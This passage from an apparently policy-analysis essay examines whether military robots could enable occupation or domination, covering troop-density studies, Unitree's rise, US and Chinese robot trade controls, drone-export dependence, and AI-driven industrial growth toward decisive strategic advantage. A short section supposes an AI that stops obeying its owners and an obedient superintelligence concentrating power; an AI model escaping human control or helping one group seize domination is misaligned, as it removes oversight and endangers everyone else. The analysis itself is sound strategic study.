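The evidence for the rule of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants is weaker than it looks. Quinlivan called his cases suggestive, and said that enough troops are necessary for success but do not guarantee it. McGrath's *Troop Density* found that the figure of 20 rested on questionable assumptions. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) compares the statistical studies, which disagree. Three of them, including the institute's own, found no meaningful relationship between troop density and the outcome. The political scientist Jeffrey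 Friedman did find one when he counted troops in the area where the fighting took place, but he found no threshold at 20 per 1,000 or at any other fixed number.

The rule still gives a sense of scale. A country of 40 million people would need:

40,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 800,000 security personnel

If an invader replaced each soldier with a $165,000 robot, the 800,000 robots would cost $132 billion, well under a fifth of annual US military spending. At the German ratio of 2.2 per 1,000 people, the invader would need only 88,000 robots, for about $14.5 billion. The population's attitude therefore affects the total cost more than any likely discount on the robots.

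This comparison doesn't account for soldiers' need to sleep. If each of the 800,000 people is on duty for eight hours a day, only about 267,000 are working at any moment. Far fewer than 800,000 robots could cover the same posts if they could do the same work and stopped only for charging and repairs.

But someone has to control the robots. If each of the 267,000 posts needs an operator at all times, and operators work eight-hour shifts, the invader needs 800,000 operators, as many people as before. If one operator can watch four robots, as some Ukrainian crews do when their machines are standing still, the number falls to 200,000, and with a hundred robots per operator it falls to 8,000. The number of people an occupation needs therefore depends mainly on how long a robot can work without attention.

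Robots would save the most manpower by ending the rotation of troops. Soldiers can't stay abroad indefinitely. Quinlivan calculated that an army that sends a fifth of its soldiers abroad at a time, for six months each, can give them two years at home between tours. Keeping 800,000 soldiers in the occupied country this way would require an army of four million, more than any army now has on active duty. Quinlivan concluded that some countries were too populous for outsiders to stabilise. Operators working from their own country would remove much of that limit.

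The $132 billion also leaves out upkeep. If a robot lasts three years on average, replacements cost another $44 billion a year, and by Doyle's estimate the invader would have to pay this for at least a decade. Mechanics have to live near the machines, along with soldiers to guard them. The robots also need fixed charging points, which make good targets, and radio or satellite links, which an enemy can jam.

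A robot can guard a bridge or watch a road, but an occupying force also has to search houses, question drivers, settle quarrels and arrest people without killing them. In Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time security personnel were police or special constables rather than soldiers. Much of this work would be in cities. Quinlivan points out that many people in poor countries live in dense settlements of flimsy shelters with no planned roads, which are very hard to patrol. Wheeled robots would struggle there more than people do.

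### How would the robots know whom to fight?

An occupier has to find insurgents among people who look just like them. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, both scholars of war, think vehicles have made modern armies worse at this. In their data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, states became less and less likely to defeat insurgents over the twentieth century. Lyall and Wilson mainly blame the mechanisation of armies after the First World War.

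An army that moves on foot and gets its food locally deals with the inhabitants every day and learns who lives where and who has a grievance. An army that travels in vehicles and brings its own fuel and rations can cross a district without speaking to anyone. It then struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders, so it can't reward the people who help it or punish only those who attack it. When it punishes the wrong people, it may create more insurgents. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq, and the one that worked more on foot did better.

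Nationalism also spread over the same two centuries, and foreign governments armed more rebels, so vehicles may be less to blame than Lyall and Wilson argue. But their explanation suggests that a robot army would struggle too, because it would have even less contact with the population than soldiers in armoured vehicles, who can get out and talk to people.

Van Wie, an American infantry officer, disputes part of this with data from the war in Iraq. He and Jacob Walden compared British and American battalions in each Iraqi district, month by month, from 2004 to 2008, and found that mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. He argues this is because soldiers behind armour have time to check a target, while soldiers in the open have to shoot back at once to protect themselves. In *Rage and the Machines*, Mehrl (2023) found no relationship between mechanisation and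 the number of civilians killed in conflicts from 1989 to 2016, so the benefit may have been specific to Iraq.

If Van Wie is right, an operator who is in no danger might be even more careful. But his main case also shows what robots lack. In 2006 an American armoured brigade arrived in the Iraqi city of Ramadi, where insurgents controlled most of the streets and attacked nearly 100 times a day. The brigade used tanks and armoured vehicles to clear out the insurgents. It then set up 12 outposts among the inhabitants and sent out more patrols on foot. As the insurgents lost control, local people gave American and Iraqi forces the information they needed to find the rest. Violence fell steadily over nine months.

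Robots could have helped with the clearing. The thousands of ground robots that the United States used in Iraq spared soldiers some of the dangerous work with roadside bombs, but they did not replace the garrison. At the peak of the American troop surge in 2007, American, allied and Iraqi forces still numbered about 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. Violence fell the following year while the number of robots was growing, but so much else had changed, including some tribes switching sides, that we can't attribute much of the decline to robots.

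Cheap sensors and AI might supply some of the information that an army loses when it stops talking to people. Every patrolling robot carries cameras and could record faces, number plates and voices all day. Software could translate conversations and detect when a stranger arrives in a street. American forces tried earlier versions of this in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they collected fingerprints and other biometric records. In Baghdad, their commanders used a program that mapped events across the city as they happened. Shaw describes signature strikes, in which American drones attacked unidentified people whose movements fitted a suspicious pattern.

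Patterns are risky evidence because insurgents are rare. Suppose 20,000 of the 40 million inhabitants are insurgents, and an AI system correctly identifies 99 percent of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

- insurgents flagged: 0.99 × 20,000 = 19,800
- other people flagged: 0.01 × 39,980,000 = 399,800

Fewer than one in twenty people on the list are insurgents. An occupier that arrested everyone on it would lock up about 400,000 innocent people and give their families a reason to join the insurgency. If the system wrongly flagged only 1 person in 10,000, the list would contain about 4,000 innocent people, and 83 percent of those on it would be insurgents.

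Better AI could help considerably in identifying insurgents. But the system would have to learn from confirmed examples, and insurgents would change their habits once they knew which patterns it detected. It would also miss much of what an informant knows, such as who hid a cousin's weapon only because he was threatened.

People inform on insurgents more readily when the insurgents can't punish them for it. A robot on every corner might provide that protection, even if people hated the robots. In Ramadi, though, the brigade protected residents by putting soldiers among them, and nobody has yet tried to win the same cooperation with machines.

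All this assumes that the occupier wants a working society. Quinlivan defines the purpose of stability operations as creating enough order for ordinary civil life to continue. A ruler who wants only a port, a mine or empty land could use robots to drive the inhabitants out or kill them, and would need to know much less about them. But if the people stay, brutality doesn't remove the need for a large force. In Punjab, where critics accused the Indian forces of disappearances and summary executions, the campaign still took 115,000 soldiers and police.

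### Do robots favour attack or defence?

An occupation can begin only after an invasion succeeds, and robots might make invasions harder. In *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, Rossiter and Layton (2024) say robots are not offensive or defensive by nature, even though many combine mobility with firepower, which is how scholars have usually defined an offensive weapon. Robots do so many jobs on land, at sea and in the air that Rossiter and Layton think whether they favor attack or defense depends on how armies use them.

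Weapons that favour defence can also help an invader, as they did at Omdurman. Machine guns favour whoever stays still and shoots at people crossing open ground. Kitchener's army advanced to within reach of the Sudanese capital and let the Sudanese attack it there. A modern invader could use robots in a similar way, quickly seizing a strip of land and lining it with drones and remotely controlled guns. The invaded country would then have to attack to get its land back.

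Evidence from recent wars suggests that military robots help the defender more than the attacker when both sides are well equipped. Antonio Calcara and colleagues argue that drones give an attacker no great advantage against an enemy with good air defences. Azerbaijan used drones successfully in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, but against a weaker opponent, and soldiers still had to take and hold the ground. In Ukraine, drones inflict heavy losses on either army when it attempts a large advance, because an attacker has to move more than a defender who is already dug in. The 28 ground robots that apparently failed to break through near Lyman faced the same difficulty as soldiers would have.

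A smaller country has other advantages at home. Its robots travel a short way to the front, its mechanics live nearby, and its crews can scan the roads in advance, while an invader has to ship everything in and protect it along the way. The smaller country also needs fewer people to hold a trench or a crossroads if machines guard it, which matters most to the side with fewer people.

These advantages shrink once the defending army has lost. Insurgents who drive out a great power usually do it by killing enough of its soldiers to make its government or voters want to leave, rather than by destroying its army. That is much harder if most of their targets are machines, and a rich country could afford $44 billion a year in replacements for a long time. The insurgents would probably attack the mechanics, the charging points and the local people who worked for the occupier instead.

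Robots therefore help a small country most if it has them before the invasion. It would need stocks of machines, trained crews and a supply of parts from somewhere the invader could not bomb or blockade.

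## Can one country keep military robots to itself?

A small country can stock up on robots before an invasion only if it can build them or find a seller. To dominate such countries, a leading power has to stay ahead long enough to use its advantage. Robot dogs are the best test so far of how long a lead in robotics lasts. The American military paid for much of the research behind them, but a Chinese company, Unitree, now sells most robot dogs.

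### How Unitree overtook the Americans

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in 2016. In his master's thesis at Shanghai University that year, he called the work of MIT's robotics laboratory "pioneering" and cited a University of Pennsylvania paper that the US Army had funded. Ben Katz, who helped develop MIT's Mini Cheetah, later described the robot's motors in his own thesis, and within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies of them on the shopping site AliExpress.

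Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go robots matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree says on its website that it developed its motors, gears and controllers independently. João Ramos, who worked in the same MIT laboratory, says Unitree copied Mini Cheetah's shape, structure and design, but did the engineering that made the robot possible to mass-produce. The Americans had published their results for anyone to use, so Unitree did nothing underhanded.

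In 2025 Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids. Its main American counterpart in the military market is Ghost Robotics, whose founder, Gavin Kenneally, was one of the Pennsylvania researchers. Ghost has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robots in total, mostly to military and government customers. The first was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs.

Ghost's Vision 60, which is built for harsh conditions, costs at least $165,000. Unitree's Go2 starts at $1,600, about a hundredth of that, but it is a small, light machine. Unitree's larger B series is a closer match and costs just under $100,000 in the United States. *Quadruped State of The Market* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli, 2025) estimates that Unitree's best four-legged robots are up to 50 percent cheaper than Western ones.

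Many American buyers chose the cheaper robots. The Wire China reports that the police in Topeka, Kansas, bought three Unitree dogs for $14,611 in total, while Los Angeles acquired one Boston Dynamics robot priced at $277,918. A Topeka police spokesman said other companies had much better products that his department could not afford. In September 2023 even the US Army got a waiver from "buy American" rules to order two Go2s. The Army wrote in its paperwork that American companies did not offer enough robots "of a satisfactory quality".

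Unitree says it designs its products for civilians and does no business with anyone connected to the military, but Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot. Unitree may still be telling the truth, because an army can buy a commercial robot and add a weapon without the maker's help, as American Marines did with a rocket launcher. So a company's civilian purpose won't keep its robots out of armies.

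About seven years passed between the Army-funded motors of 2016 and the launch of Unitree's Go2 in 2023. By Doyle's estimate of how long conquest takes, a seven-year lead would probably be too short to build an empire. However, the United States never tried to keep this technology to itself. Unitree's success shows how fast published research can spread, and a secret design might have taken longer to copy.

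### Why the factories are in China

Motors and the parts around them make up 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a robot dog's components, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Unitree's simple gears, with ratios often below 10 to 1, are cheap, but they wear out faster than other kinds and need heavier motors as the robot gets bigger. The motors in one of Unitree's industrial models weigh more than three times as much as the Go2's, and its large robots tend to wobble. The design therefore suits small robots better than the large ones an army would want for carrying loads.

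Unitree also saves money on sensors. It buys laser scanners from Chinese suppliers for a few hundred dollars, or makes its own, while a Western scanner can cost close to $2,000. Boston Dynamics reportedly refuses to use Chinese components, so it can't save money the same way.

Unitree's suppliers of motors, gears and other components cluster around its base in Hangzhou, and motor companies in Shenzhen compete fiercely on price and speed. An engineer there can try a new part quickly. American robot makers pay several times as much for components. China also refines most of the minerals used in the magnets in robot motors.

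Chinese government policy helped build this industry. In 2015 President Xi Jinping set out a ten-year plan for China to lead several industries, including robotics, and the country has since put money into low-profit manufacturing. American venture capitalists preferred software companies, which promise higher returns. Katz decided not to manufacture his motors because he thought nobody would buy them. Jaret Riddick, who oversaw the Army's research project, said the project did start an American industry, but because that industry lacked support for large-scale production, Unitree "just kind of consumed that space".

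Martina lists subsidies and a tolerance for heavy losses among the reasons for China's success in such industries. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who priced the parts in two Unitree models, concluded that the company earns high margins. Both could be right if the subsidies went mainly to Unitree's suppliers. But if Unitree makes money on each robot, its low prices should last even if the government cuts subsidies.

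This leaves American military robots dependent on China, a country they might have to fight. Ghost Robotics moved its motor supply from China to South Korea two years ago, but Kenneally says it is still hard to avoid Chinese magnets and some metal parts. A South Korean defence company bought 60 percent of Ghost for $240 million in 2024, and Ghost is considering production in Taiwan. Kenneally sees "absolutely no path forward" without allies. The 800,000 robots that might occupy a country of 40 million people would each need about a dozen motors if they had legs. China could refuse to supply the magnets for those motors.

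### Trade barriers on both sides

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing limits what the US military can buy from Unitree but does not stop anyone else from buying its robots.

On July 28 the Federal Communications Commission went further and stopped approving new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices". Companies need the commission's approval before they can sell devices that use radio in the United States. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026), the ban covers a broad range of mobile robots that weigh over two kilograms and use sensors, network connections and AI software to move and navigate by themselves.

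The ban names no country, though Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says it is widely understood to target China. The Pentagon can exempt individual models or whole classes of robot. If Ghost designed a new robot and built it in Taiwan, that robot would presumably need an exemption too.

The FCC's notice (2026) gives two reasons: the United States should not depend on foreign suppliers, and a hostile government could use the robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer" them. Security researchers have given the second reason some support, reporting that they could hack a Unitree humanoid through its Bluetooth connection and that it sent sound and pictures to servers in China. Unitree told The Wire China that it takes no private data without the user's permission and would fix any weakness that customers clearly described. One of the researchers said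 the company had turned down his offer to help with repairs.

The ban does not remove the robots Americans already have. The Chinese lawyers 蒋, 熊 and 叶 (2026), in *准入式贸易管控*, explain that companies can keep importing and selling models the FCC approved earlier, and can update their software until at least January 2029. Unitree warned investors that it might not be able to sell future models in the United States, but said its main existing products remained authorised (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). An analyst at the research firm Omdia expected the effect on Chinese robot makers to be "minimal", because many had low hopes for American sales and were looking to Europe instead (reported in Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*). Investors seem to have agreed, valuing Unitree at about $9 billion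 just before its shares began trading in August.

*China threatens retaliation against US humanoid robot ban* (The News International, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the ban "severely damages" economic relations. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "unilateral bullying". *China vows to protect firms after US robot, inverter import bans* (Tao, Chi and Ma, 2026) cites analysts in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, who argued that the United States wanted to preserve its hegemony in science and technology and would slow its own research. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but American researchers do rely on these robots. Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University told The Wire China that no American company sells one that an academic laboratory could reasonably afford. China then took countermeasures, including its first national-security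 investigation into foreign trade.

Four months after the American ban, China restricted its own exports. From December 29, 2026, exporters will need a licence for any four-legged robot that passes even one of several thresholds, which China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026) sets out:

- a weight of 80 kilograms with the battery, or 65 without it
- a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour
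- a range of 15 kilometres
- a jump of 60 centimetres or a climb of 30 centimetres
- steady operation at 55°C or at −30°C
- radio or satellite communication

BigDog, which weighed 109 kilograms, would have needed a licence. The order also covers powerful joints for such robots, and software and know-how for all legged robots, including the methods that let groups of robots work together.

Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson said armies could use these products for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. In the Associated Press's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026), Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology, says China wants to keep sensitive technology away from foreign militaries. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports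 that Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2 percent after China announced the controls.

China's export controls will probably slow foreign armies down, especially those that hoped to buy Chinese joints for their own robots, but are unlikely to give China a monopoly. The controls don't apply to ordinary wheeled or tracked vehicles, which do almost all the work of ground robots in Ukraine, and they exempt finished humanoids. Ghost Robotics and Boston Dynamics already know how to build robot dogs without Chinese designs. But China can approve exports to a friendly government and refuse them to its rivals.

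### What decides how fast a weapon spreads

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an army has to change to use it. The cost includes the price of each weapon and is lower when civilian industry already makes the parts. Change is hardest for old organisations that rarely experiment and define their purpose narrowly.

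A weapon that is cheap and fits into an army's existing habits should spread quickly, so its first user gains only a short lead. If a weapon is expensive but doesn't require much reorganisation, only rich states can adopt it. Aircraft carriers are expensive, and they are hard to use well because a navy has to learn to run an airfield at sea. The United States has therefore stayed ahead in carriers since the Second World War.

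Some innovations are cheap but require major changes in how an organisation works. Horowitz's example is suicide bombing, which almost any armed group could afford. Newer groups adopted it, while older ones with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not. In such cases the richest organisation doesn't necessarily have the advantage.

Remotely driven ground vehicles are cheap for an army, and their motors, cameras and radios have civilian uses. Using them takes some reorganisation, since units need crews, workshops and commanders who know what the machines can do. Even so, the vehicles spread through the Ukrainian army within months, and Russia uses them too. Horowitz's theory predicts this rapid spread, but war also sped it up, so an army at peace might take much longer.

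Robot dogs have become cheap enough for a police department in Kansas to afford, but armies still have few uses for them. So far, buying them has spread further than any new way of fighting with them. A country could buy a thousand Unitree Go2s this year without becoming much more powerful. Knuhtsen and colleagues think Unitree's own software does little beyond programmed movements and remote control, so the buyer would have to find a thousand operators or develop better software.

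Large autonomous fleets would probably spread most slowly. Their owner would need reliable software, computers, secure communications and a great deal of data, and its officers would have to learn to direct hundreds of machines that make many decisions on their own. Research on drones provides some evidence for this. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) compiled the first systematic data on which countries acquire drones. It found that countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to want them, but that technological capacity strongly predicted whether a country obtained the most sophisticated ones.

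The United States leads in the AI that serves as a robot's "brain", while China leads in making the body, according to the Associated Press. The United States could therefore keep its lead in autonomy longer than it kept its lead in robot dogs. But software costs almost nothing to copy once someone has stolen or published it. The Chinese robot maker Unitree also lets outsiders control its robots' motors directly, and it benefits when researchers at leading universities publish walking and navigation software for its robots.

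If organisation matters as much as Horowitz argues, the armies with the most practice, rather than the richest, could lead. By that measure Ukraine and Russia are ahead of the United States and China, since their crews learn every day which machines fail and why. The planned American Autonomous Warfare Command is partly an attempt to make organisational changes without a war.

### How sellers gain influence

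The spread of military robots makes it harder for one country to dominate all the others by force. But a country that supplies the robots can gain power over its buyers. The trade in military drones, which is older than the trade in armed ground robots, shows how this can happen.

In November 2019 Libya's internationally backed government was losing a civil war to the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. Turkey offered it Bayraktar TB2 drones in exchange for concessions on oil and gas deposits off the Libyan coast. Turkey also provided pilots, training and equipment to jam enemy radios and radar. With this help the government drove Haftar's forces back from the capital, Tripoli, and they had to accept a ceasefire.

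The Libyan government survived, but it now relied on Turkish equipment, training and methods. Turkey had become its main military supporter without conquering anything. This relationship is not an empire by Doyle's definition, because a government that accepts help can still govern its own country. The relationship could become domination if the government had no other supplier and Turkey could withdraw its help at will.

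SIPRI sorts arms-exporting countries into three types by motive. Hegemonic sellers want influence over their buyers, whether or not they already have it. Industrial sellers mainly want profit. Restrictive sellers supply only a few trusted countries because they worry about what others might do with the weapons.

SIPRI lists 294 sales or transfers of military drones between 2001 and 2023, 275 of them by five countries. The table shows which type best fits each of the five, and how often that country made another deal with the same buyer at the time of the drone sale or within three years.

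| Seller | Closest type | Drone deals | Also sold electronic warfare equipment | Also agreed joint production or investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Industrial | 101 | 30% | 36% |
| United States | Restrictive | 82 | 43% | 2% |
| Turkey | Hegemonic | 42 | 83% | 38% |
| China | Hegemonic | 39 | 51% | 15% |
| Iran | Hegemonic, less clearly | 11 | 36% | 36% |

Turkey and China took the most advantage of their drone sales. Turkey sold anti-drone equipment to all of its drone buyers, and China sold it to 85 percent of its buyers. Turkey also agreed to train pilots after 24 percent of its sales, compared with 2 percent for the United States. Israel sold to 39 countries, more than Turkey or China, but offered little training and focused on business partnerships. Iran had only seven buyers, including some that other sellers would not supply, and was unusually willing to fly drones jointly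 with its buyers.

The United States fits its type badly. Only 38 of its 82 drone deals were with NATO allies, and it followed 60 percent of the deals with sales of crewed aircraft, which make a buyer depend on American parts and training for decades. The distinction between Turkey and Israel is also unclear, since both agreed to joint production about equally often.

These figures can't show that drones caused the later deals, because countries on good terms buy many things from each other. They don't show that buyers did what the sellers wanted, either. They also leave out small commercial drones and loitering munitions, which are the cheapest drones and probably the easiest to replace with another country's. Sellers may therefore have less power over the whole market than the table suggests.

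Sellers can create dependence in three ways. One is to bundle a drone with jammers, radar or other equipment designed to work with it. The buyer gets a better system for its money, but a drone from another country may not work with that equipment.

Lock-in also makes it expensive to change suppliers. Only Turkish companies make the small guided rockets that fit some Turkish drones, and customers must return to Turkey for repairs to the cameras and updates to the targeting software. Crews trained on one system find it easier to keep using it.

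The third is a very low price. China has sold drones for 50 to 75 percent less than similar American models. If low prices drive other sellers out of the market, the remaining seller can later ask for more money or for political favours.

Some sellers also keep control of the weapons they export. A senior Turkish defence official, İsmail Demir, said exported Turkish drones contain a "kill switch" so that nobody can use them against Turkey or in conflicts contrary to its interests. Another official said they carry satellite trackers. An army that relied on such drones could lose the use of them in the middle of a war if it displeased the seller. This power is close to domination in Pettit's sense, and the American government fears the same thing from Chinese robots.

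Buyers can limit this dependence, as Pakistan has done. Between 2011 and 2019 China sold Pakistan more than 100 drones, including 48 at a deep discount in 2018. Pakistan then found that one model needed Chinese missiles, which often failed. It turned to Turkey, which sold it TB2 drones in 2021 and the larger Akinci in 2022. Pakistan still depends on foreign suppliers, but each now has to worry that Pakistan will buy from the other. Pakistan also used what it had learned from China to build its own drone.

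Buyers of ground robots should have even more choice, because these vehicles are simpler than large drones and more countries can make them. If the war in Ukraine stops, Ukrainian and Russian manufacturers may look for customers abroad, which would give small countries more suppliers. Those countries would still need to check who controls the software updates and the satellite link, and whether anyone abroad can switch the machines off.

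## Could advanced AI and robot factories give one group decisive power?

The United States lost its lead in robot dogs within about seven years, after a Chinese company built on published American research. Advanced AI might make a lead last longer if it let the leader improve faster than rivals could copy. In the extreme case, the leader would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

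*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition than Bostrom's, requiring that the leader be able to get its way through every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. A state that could conquer everyone this year but not next year would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one.

The danger that people will use AI to dominate others may last for as long as the machines obey their owners and rivals stay behind, with no peak. Some people expect it to be greatest while AI can design weapons and run factories but still obeys its owners. Before that, the owners need engineers, workers and soldiers, who can refuse. If the AI later stops obeying, no ruler or company controls the machines, and the danger is then from the AI itself. But as long as the AI obeys, greater capability adds to the danger, because an obedient superintelligence would give its owner even more power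 than a less capable AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that an AI under its owner's full control would still threaten the owner's rivals.

### From research to robots

In the proposed path to decisive power, AI first speeds up research, including research on AI itself. The improved AI then designs and controls better robots. These robots build factories, power stations and more robots, and their owner turns part of the output into weapons.

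80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a possible feedback loop in AI research. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, and those copies improve the software again. The process speeds up if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the software. Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in March 2025 that three years of AI progress would most likely fit into one. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has been more than tripling each year, so three years of progress in one could turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million.

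In early 2026 the measured effect was much smaller. 80,000 Hours estimated the gain in AI researchers' productivity at perhaps 3 to 30 percent, which was consistent with an informal poll of experts and Anthropic's survey of its own staff. By August, however, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reported that researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code and that AI was producing original proofs of long-open problems in mathematics.

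Writing code is only part of research, though. If it took half of a researcher's time and AI made it ten times faster, the researcher would do less than twice as much work, because experiments and training runs would take as long as before. Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, had tried and failed to automate his own job, and he also judged that AI was not close to doing all the mental work people do.

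He nevertheless expects robots to follow quickly once AI can do every job a person can do remotely, because controlling a machine is one of those jobs. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. The machines lacked a cheap controller. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra similarly suggests in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that humanoids' software is worse than their hardware. If so, one software update could improve every robot already built.

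Current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports that the best humanoid demonstrations sort about 1,000 parcels an hour in controlled conditions, while specialised machines sort between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. Parcel sorting is also a fairly easy test, since the robot repeats similar movements in one place. A factory that built itself would need robots to lay cables, repair pumps and replace each other's worn-out joints. In *Humanoid robots*, the consultancy McKinsey thinks full-scale deployment is still years away and lists reliability and dexterity among the unsolved problems. This path to decisive power is therefore more likely to be held up by robots' handling skills than by AI research.

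### What robot labour would cost

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated what a humanoid robot would cost to run if it worked around the clock for three years. He assumed maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year, and the robot draws 0.3 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table applies his assumptions to three purchase prices.

| Price of the robot | Hardware per hour | Maintenance per hour | AI per hour | Electricity per hour | Total per hour |
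|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $3.80 | $3.80 | $10.00 | $0.03 | about $18 |
| $10,000 | $0.38 | $0.38 | close to zero | $0.03 | about $0.80 |
| $2,000 | $0.08 | $0.08 | close to zero | $0.03 | about $0.20 |

The lower prices assume that costs fall by a fifth each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price to about a tenth. The cost of the AI is the least certain figure. Todd took $10 an hour from the price of OpenAI's best model in January 2025 and expected it to become negligible within six years. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, reports that one of Nvidia's robot models needs two data-centre chips to run in real time. Those would cost $4 an hour at the $2 per chip that 80,000 Hours assumes. The investment bank William Blair is more cautious than Todd about the total cost, which it expects to fall below $10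 an hour by the early 2030s.

All these figures are for a robot working in a factory, and a robot in a war may not last three years. If an enemy drone destroys it after 30 days of continuous work, a $100,000 robot has cost about $139 an hour in hardware alone, and a $10,000 robot about $14. Cheap robot labour would therefore change what an army can build before it makes robot infantry cheap to use.

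### How fast production could grow

Unitree sold about 5,500 humanoids in 2025. To get from there to 10 million a year, output would have to grow about 1,818 times:

log₂(10,000,000 / 5,500) ≈ 10.8 doublings

At one doubling a year this takes nearly 11 years, and at two doublings a year it takes 5.4. Todd notes that many large companies have sustained growth of about 30 percent a year. At that rate it would take almost 29 years. The number of ordinary industrial robots is growing even more slowly. The consultancy Deloitte expected the total installed worldwide to rise from 5 million in 2025 to 5.5 million in 2026.

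Converting existing factories could be much quicker. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing around 135 million tonnes in total, and a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. Todd assumes that half of this capacity would carry over, which would be enough to make nearly a billion robots a year, and production might reach that rate in under five years. American car companies made a similar switch to aircraft and tanks in the Second World War. But they already had a large supply of workers and a government that bought whatever they made, whereas nobody will order a billion robots until the robots are useful.

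Raw materials would not limit production of the first 10 million robots. At 80 kilograms each, they would weigh 800,000 tonnes, about 0.6 percent of the weight of the cars built in a year. Electricity to run them would not be a limit either, since 10 million robots would draw 3 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. A billion would draw 300 gigawatts, more than half of the United States' average electricity use.

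Motors and chips would be harder to find. According to William Blair, motors and joints account for over half of a humanoid's cost, and strong neodymium magnets are among the main inputs. If each robot had 25 powered joints, 10 million would need 250 million motors a year. A country building robots on this scale against China's wishes would first need its own supply of magnets. If each robot relied on two data-centre chips, as Nvidia's model does, 10 million robots would need 20 million chips.

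### An industrial explosion

Until now, countries have had little reason to build more factories than their workers could staff. Robots that can do almost any physical job would remove this limit. Researchers at Forethought call the growth that might follow an "industrial explosion". In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First, AI directs human workers, which can raise output before good robots exist. Next, automated factories make all the parts for more automated factories. The last and most speculative phase is manufacturing with atomic precision. They discuss a case for output eventually doubling every week, but that depends on technology nobody has built.

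Binder tried to calculate the speed of growth without assuming any new technology beyond the AI. The US government publishes tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium. He combined the tables with the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it could, physical output would double about once a year. If half the output went to human consumption instead, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the shortest doubling time would be closer to two years, at today's production costs.

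This calculation shows how fast an automated economy could grow once it existed. Building one takes longer, because it has to start with today's machine tools and power stations. Binder estimates that if AI capable of all human mental work arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years. Getting there from Unitree's 5,500 would take two or more doublings a year, which depends on heavy investment and on other companies starting production at the same time.

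Binder responds to the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This works for tasks that anyone can learn quickly, but less well if the remaining task is one that few people know how to do, such as repairing the machines that make chips.

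If a country starts with a quarter of world output and doubles it twice during a two-year head start, while the others' output stays the same, it will have four units of output to their three, or 57 percent of the total. If the others then start doubling at the same speed, its share will stay at 57 percent. To pull further ahead, it would need growth that speeds up as its economy gets larger, perhaps because its AI keeps inventing better methods. Forethought examines this route because it would let one country gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone.

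Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to develop advanced AI but still win the industrial race. China already makes most robots and their parts, so it could benefit greatly from AI methods that others developed first.

### Nuclear weapons and other weapons

Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, objects that a large lead in AI and industry would not let one state dominate others that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. He told 80,000 Hours that while nuclear deterrence lasts, states will limit what they do for fear of retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear forces at once. If the rival has 400 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them and missile defences stop 90 percent of the rest, two still get through. The prospect of losing two cities may be enough to deter the attack.

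Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could defeat this protection by the mid-2030s, even with no progress in robotics. Cheap engineering would let the leader in AI build radar satellites that detect submarines by their wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Today a missile might cost $1 million and the interceptor that stops it $10 million, so the side with the missiles can outlast the defender in a spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, that advantage would reverse.

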